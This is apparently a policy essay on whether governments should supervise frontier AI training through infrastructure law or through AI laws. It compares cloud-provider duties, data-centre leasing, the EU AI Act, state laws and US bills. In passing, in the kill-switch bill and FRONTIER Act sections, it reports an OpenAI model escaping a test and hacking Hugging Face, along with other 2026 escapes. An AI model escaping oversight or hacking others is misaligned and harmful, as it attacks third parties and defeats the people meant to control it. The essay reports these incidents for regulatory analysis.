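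Rules about identifying customers, unlike rules about security, would miss a provider's own training runs. If SpaceX had to identify anyone who rented a large cluster at Colossus 2, it would report Anthropic but not its own laboratory, which isn't a customer. A government could then learn about Anthropic's training run but not about the training of Grok 5 in the same building. To avoid this, the law would have to treat an in-house laboratory as a customer or place a separate reporting duty on companies that train their own models.

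### Data centres built for one developer

Anthropic is also moving towards an arrangement between renting from a cloud company and owning a data centre. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years. That is slightly more than the $121.3 billion minimum Anthropic has promised Google, which is Anthropic's largest cloud commitment according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The two sums may overlap, because some spending appears in more than one figure in the prospectus.

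Anthropic (2025) announced the first of its custom-built sites, in Texas and New York, with the data-centre company Fluidstack, and said they would support frontier research. The first site in the Direct programme opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

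Such a site probably wouldn't fall under an own-use exclusion, because the company that runs the building does so for somebody else, even though the site would look like Anthropic's own to a visitor.

There may be no cloud company to observe the computing. One company runs the building, and another may own the chips. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing vehicle that bought Google chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Such a vehicle holds assets and collects rent, so it would have little use for data on how busy the chips are. An identity check would reveal only the tenant's name, which is already public. The building's operator could still measure the power supply and, in an emergency, cut it off.

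Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer companies observing its operations. It warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could learn about its business and computing needs from supplying it. A government that relied on cloud companies to report training runs would depend on the same knowledge. If more training moves to sites like these, reporting duties would have to fall on the operator or the developer.

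### Why the United States decides most cases

A European, Korean or Singaporean designation usually governs the service a provider offers there. Amazon has security duties under NIS2 for its European cloud business, and European financial supervisors have designated it as a critical supplier to banks. Neither gives a European authority much control over the cluster in Indiana that Amazon rents to Anthropic. A lawyer could argue that NIS2 covers any system a company uses for its European services, wherever it is, but the Indiana cluster serves an American customer, probably through a different legal entity, and a European inspector can't enter the building without American consent.

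Singapore's cybersecurity commissioner can designate some computer systems located abroad, but only if an essential service in Singapore depends on them. A cluster in Texas that trains a model wouldn't qualify.

The owner's nationality makes little difference either. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, will own and pay for some new American data centres that Anthropic rents (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Australia's and Singapore's infrastructure laws don't apply to a building in the United States just because an Australian or Singaporean investor paid for it.

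Epoch AI's list includes one European site, at Sines in Portugal. The cloud company Nscale owns the computers and Microsoft uses them. In April 2026 the site had the computing power of about 32,000 H100s, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about three months. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by September 2027. The same run would then take about six days, and how NIS2 treats clusters with a single customer would start to matter in practice.

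The other large foreign sites are mostly in countries outside the six jurisdictions. OpenAI is due to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI expects the site to have the computing power of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, which would make it one of the largest in the world. A site in Johor, Malaysia, run by DayOne, was due to reach the equivalent of 490,000 H100s in October 2026. Epoch AI doesn't name its user. American export controls give Washington some influence over who may use both sites.

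American lawmakers therefore have by far the most frontier training to regulate, although their infrastructure regime is currently the least demanding. The pending incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA would probably require the operators of most large American sites to report attacks, but not to report what they are training.

### Training spread over several sites

A duty on a single provider becomes weaker if developers can split a training run between sites or companies. How much weaker depends on who runs the sites. If one company links several of its own campuses, it still knows about the whole run, and a law can account for this by counting the company's total compute instead of each building's. If the sites belong to different companies, each provider sees only its own part.

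There is little evidence that developers train frontier models across several campuses today. Epoch AI describes multi-campus clusters as uncommon and says companies have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. *Data Centers 2026* calls training across buildings and campuses a growing industry focus and cites Google's groups of campuses in Ohio and around Omaha. Those campuses show that Google has suitable sites close together, but not that it has trained one of its best models on several of them at once.

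Developers have also kept building larger single sites. The computing power of the largest has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, Colossus 2 has the power of about 1.5 million H100s and could complete 10²⁶ operations in roughly two days. A developer with access to such a site has no technical need to spread a run of that size across several sites. Much larger runs may soon require connecting sites, because Epoch AI expects none to be much bigger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

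Developers already spread their overall work across suppliers. Anthropic uses four families of chips from several suppliers, and its own software decides which tasks run where. This saves money and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. As a result, Amazon's records alone would greatly understate Anthropic's research computing, even if every large training run stayed in one place. A limit on a developer's total computing would need figures from all its suppliers or from the developer itself.

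### What cooperation between governments would add

Governments could combine what their providers report. If a developer used one cluster in Portugal and another in the Emirates, each host government would see only part of the developer's computing, and the two would have to exchange records to learn the total. Common definitions would help too, since officials can't add up figures that measure different things. An agreement could also let one country's inspectors visit a site at another's request, as European authorities can already do for each other under NIS2.

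Coverage depends heavily on the choice of partners. If the European Union, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia adopted the same strict duties and dropped every own-use exclusion, they would not cover any of the 28 sites. Malaysia would add one and the United States 26. For the next few years, the Emirates and Malaysia would probably be more useful partners than some countries with much more detailed infrastructure laws.

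An agreement among the smaller group could still help. A developer facing strict rules in the United States might look for a site elsewhere, but it would have less to gain by moving if the likely alternatives had already agreed on similar rules. The agreement would mostly prepare for American rules and would do little until the United States adopted some. It would also leave out Chinese developers that train at home, unless China joined.

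### Supervising a few large owners directly

Some of these gaps matter less if a government deals with the largest owners individually. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Oracle own the computers at 25 of the 28 sites. A small team of officials could know all seven companies well, visit the sites and agree on security measures suited to each. NIS2 supervisors, by contrast, have to divide their time among thousands of companies.

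Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI found these without any legal power to demand information, and a government with its own satellites and access to electricity records should do better. Under an own-use exclusion, officials could therefore still find a big data centre, but they would lose the right to inspect it and to require security measures there.

However, these owners would be hard to supervise. They have far more engineers than any regulator, and several have invested in the developers they supply. A regulator that relies on seven companies for information may also become reluctant to confront them. Officials would need legal powers that didn't depend on the owners' goodwill, and enough technical staff to check what the companies told them.

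Whether ownership will stay so concentrated is also uncertain. SpaceX may increase its share. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) estimate its plan for 2027 at about 13 gigawatts and identify sites for more than 9 of them. By comparison, all 99 data centres in Epoch AI's dataset have a combined 15.7 gigawatts.

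The leases behind Anthropic Direct, by contrast, increase the number of owners by bringing in investment funds, financing vehicles and smaller operators such as Fluidstack and TeraWulf. More efficient training would increase the number further, since a company with a much smaller site could then supply enough computing for a frontier model. A government that chose seven companies to supervise in 2026 would need to review the list often.

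## Why use infrastructure law rather than a law about AI training?

A government that wants to supervise the owners of the largest training sites can extend its infrastructure laws or pass a law about AI training. Supervision can begin sooner under infrastructure law because its regulators already exist, but a law about training can bind the developer, which knows what it is building and can decide to stop.

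### Using existing regulators

European authorities can already inspect cloud companies, and Britain's Ofcom and Singapore's IMDA will gain similar powers over data centres once their new laws take effect. These regulators know or will know which companies run the sites, and they have channels for incident reports. A new AI agency would have to build all this first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of three AI bills in Congress, would not take effect for 18 months.

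A new agency might also be weak. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that another of these bills, as introduced in July 2026, gave nearly all its tasks to a new under secretary but did little to set up an office. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts.

Infrastructure regulators mostly know how to keep services running. An inspector who can check a backup generator may not be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Using an existing agency would save time mainly because it already has the right to enter providers' buildings. It would save less time than it seems to, because the government would have to hire the same scarce AI specialists wherever it put them.

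Some American lawmakers want to give an infrastructure agency a role in regulating AI developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and security incidents the bill covered, and would need many more technical staff to do so. In emergencies such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. These orders would go to the AI company rather than to its compute provider, so the bill would regulate developers even though it relies on an infrastructure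 agency.

Courts may also read the purposes of existing powers narrowly, and American courts can be especially strict. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court did not let the Environmental Protection Agency use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised such an important step. A cloud company could make a similar argument against a regulator that used a rule about outages to stop a training run. Lawmakers could prevent this by amending the infrastructure statute, but then they would have to debate AI training anyway, and infrastructure law would lose much of the advantage of already being in force.

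### The number of companies and the cost to small ones

A law about AI developers could focus on a handful of firms as easily as a law about compute providers could. Seven companies own the computers at 25 of the 28 largest sites that Epoch AI lists, so a regulator could know each of them well. There are also few frontier developers. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act.

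Infrastructure laws cover many companies that will never host a frontier run. NIS2, for example, applies to a cloud provider with 50 employees. Suppose a duty to check customers costs a provider €500,000 a year in staff. That is 5% of turnover for a firm with €10 million a year, but 0.0005% for one with €100 billion. The small firm might have to raise its prices or sell itself to a larger one.

Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to providers that can supply large AI clusters, and to customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This reasoning is convincing if lawmakers write those limits into the duty, but not if they simply add the duty to a law that already covers the whole cloud industry.

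### Privileges for data-centre owners

Designation can bring benefits as well as duties, such as the exemption from planned emergency power cuts that critical data centres have in Britain.

Critical infrastructure status can give a data centre priority for electricity and emergency help. The public benefits from this when the data centre keeps a hospital's records available, but much less when the site only trains models. In an electricity shortage, the developer could continue its training run while other businesses shut down, and a government worried about the run would be helping to finish it. Owners also have a reason to campaign for the benefits and against the duties, and the British designation of 2024 gave them only the benefits. A legislature could avoid these problems by tying power and emergency help to the essential services a site supports, and duties about training to the amount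 of computing.

Data-centre law could also be used to press the industry to accept AI legislation, rather than as a substitute for it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until legislation protected the public from the dangers of AI. But developers could still train at the sites they already have.

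### Political support and foreign customers

Security rules are easy to support because a politician can vote to protect hospitals from hackers without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. All of Singapore's MPs backed the Digital Infrastructure Act.

That support doesn't always extend to the agency in charge. An American law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules. Political objections to CISA have helped delay the law's long-term renewal, according to a news story on ArcaMax.

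Rules for AI developers have become more popular. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The signatories, which ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, cited the summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. Infrastructure law is still less controversial, but by a smaller margin than two years ago.

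Oversight through cloud companies may cause suspicion abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that it could affect American providers' ability to sell to foreign customers, including public bodies. A hospital in Munich will never train a frontier model, but it might leave an American cloud if it heard that officials in Washington could ask what customers were computing. A high compute threshold would exempt the hospital, but the hospital would have to trust the threshold to stay high. A law that makes developers report on themselves avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the cloud company's other customers.

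### The Mercatus critique

According to the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay from early 2024, American critical infrastructure policy is too broad to support any regulation of AI. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, perfume and vehicle paint. The commercial facilities sector includes casinos, hotels and the country's 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. By CISA's figures, which may overlap, three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors make up more than half of the American economy.

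The critical infrastructure sectors were defined broadly because, after the attacks of September 2001, officials wanted to hear about threats from as many industries as possible, and an unneeded warning does a company little harm. This breadth causes problems when Congress attaches duties to the same sectors. The agency can't supervise every company, so it may follow the personal interests of whoever is in charge. Companies can't tell whether a rule will apply to them and may delay investments until they find out.

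The main example in a Mercatus Center essay is a 2023 bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on AI systems that directly manage or operate critical infrastructure. On the essay's reading, the bill could have covered driverless taxis and the software that controls a data centre's cooling, although its supporters thought it was narrow. It would not have covered a frontier model being trained in that data centre, because the model would not be operating any infrastructure.

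The essay concerns AI that infrastructure companies use, not the computers developers use to train it. Its objection has little force against a rule with a high numerical threshold, which would cover a few dozen sites, but more against an American plan that made sector membership the test, as the CIRCIA reporting rule does.

The Mercatus Center favours a much shorter list of "systemically important" infrastructure, an idea from a 2020 congressional commission. But if officials chose sites by how much harm their failure would do, they could easily leave out a site that only trains models.

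### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls "providers". It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips could exceed that threshold in under six days. The Commission can also apply the label to a model trained with less compute if it considers the model equally capable.

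The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it, so the notice may arrive before the run is over. It must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks

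A voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and ask the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

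Companies that only rent out computers have no duties under this part of the act. A developer that rents its cluster can protect the physical infrastructure only through its contract with the cloud company, so the act may improve data-centre security indirectly. The act's main limit is that it covers only models that developers put on the EU market. If a developer trained a model in Portugal and released it only in Asia, it would normally have no duties to the Commission, though NIS2 would still apply to the company running the data centre.

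### The laws of California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to warn the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The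 maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state could steal a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless someone was injured or killed as a result.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives large developers similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

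Neither law makes a compute provider identify customers, report training runs or stop a customer's work. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether they intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources such a customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 left these duties out.

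In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that California go further with developers by setting baseline safety standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendation is not yet law.

### The three bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

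| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | None described | None described | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Duties for compute providers | None described | None described | None described |

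The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. The original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows what such a law could add to infrastructure rules. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents, which include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if no one is harmed. Developers would therefore have had to report escapes like those of summer 2026, which infrastructure law leaves the victims to report. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally.

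One weakness of the original text is that the regulator may raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 already fall below the threshold. The text also defines several classes of developer but no class of compute provider, so it would cover Google for training its own models but not for renting chips to Anthropic.

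Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law, and Hashim and colleagues compare it to the Trump administration's current practice. Because the licence covers release, a developer could apparently train a dangerous model before asking for permission to release it.

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into training. Its sponsors first published an outline on 19 November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to their development. Computing is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could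 presumably require a limit on it. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, without the 18-month wait.

CAISI could check such a limit against cloud companies' billing records, so a duty to supply them would fit the bill well.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by their capabilities instead of by the number of computing operations used to train them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That definition holds up better as training becomes more efficient, but a cloud company couldn't apply it because it can't see what a model can do.

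None of these bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will then have to introduce their bills again.

### How the two kinds of law could work together

Heim and colleagues want duties on compute providers to complement rules for developers rather than replace them. Their main reason is that regulators now rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and these companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A compute provider's records would give regulators information from a different company.

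Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator of every training run above 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer plans a run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations on 50,000 rented chips. It tells the regulator where and when the run will take place and which safety tests it will carry out during it, and receives a reference number. Before handing over the cluster, the cloud company asks the developer for the number and confirms it with the regulator, but doesn't have to decide whether the plan is safe.

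The cloud company then reports how many chips the developer uses and for how long. After 58 days the chips could have performed 10²⁶ operations, well above the planned figure. The regulator asks the developer to explain the difference. The developer may have run other experiments, which its logs should show. If the logs don't account for the difference, the regulator sends inspectors.

Suppose a test halfway through a training run shows that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The regulator orders the developer to pause. Most developers would obey, because they have a business to protect. If this one refuses, the regulator orders the cloud company to suspend the developer's cluster. The company keeps the saved copies of the model locked, so that the developer can resume if it wins an appeal and investigators can examine the model if it doesn't.

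An order to shut down a training run needs a clear legal basis in the law about training, since the cloud service is working normally. The cloud company also needs protection from being sued for breaking its contract. According to the Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, someone must also decide in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and must test the procedure.

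Preparation matters because a company can carry out a narrow order only if it already knows who its customers are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reports.

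The design works less well for Google, Meta and SpaceX when they train on their own computers, because no outside provider can confirm the facts or cut off the service. The regulator would have to rely on its own inspectors and meters, and on penalties large enough to make the company comply.

### Which parts exist

The closest American bill is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced two weeks before that Congress ended. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to follow testing standards during training and cybersecurity standards that CISA had developed or chosen. Before releasing each model, they would have had to evaluate it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The government could have taken up to 90 days to review the results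 and then prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly ignored the ban would have faced up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would have required cloud companies and chip sellers to identify foreign customers and their owners, and to report those who might threaten national security. Owners of any data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have had to report their names and its location. But cloud companies would not have had to confirm what developers said about their training runs, and the bill gave no one the power to stop a run or make a provider cut off a customer.

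| Part of the design | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Developer tells a regulator about a large model | EU; South Korea, through its reports on risk management |
| Developer must assess and reduce catastrophic risks | EU; South Korea in part; California, under the developer's own published framework |
| Compute provider must secure its service | EU, South Korea; Australia for some sites; planned in Singapore and the UK |
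| Provider checks who large customers are | Data centres abroad that use American chips, to find owners from China and other embargoed countries |
| Provider confirms facts about a training run | Nowhere; the US proposed reports on foreign customers' runs in 2024 |
| Provider must cut off a dangerous run while its own service works normally | Nowhere clearly; the pending British bill might allow such an order |

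The European Union has most of the necessary rules, but nothing connects them. National authorities supervise cloud companies under NIS2, and the Commission supervises developers under the AI Act. When the Commission wants information about a model, it asks the developer, and no rule requires the cloud company to confirm the answer. South Korea could connect the two kinds of supervision more easily, because its science ministry already receives both developers' safety reports and data centres' outage reports. The ministry would still need a statute allowing it to ask a data centre about a customer's training run.
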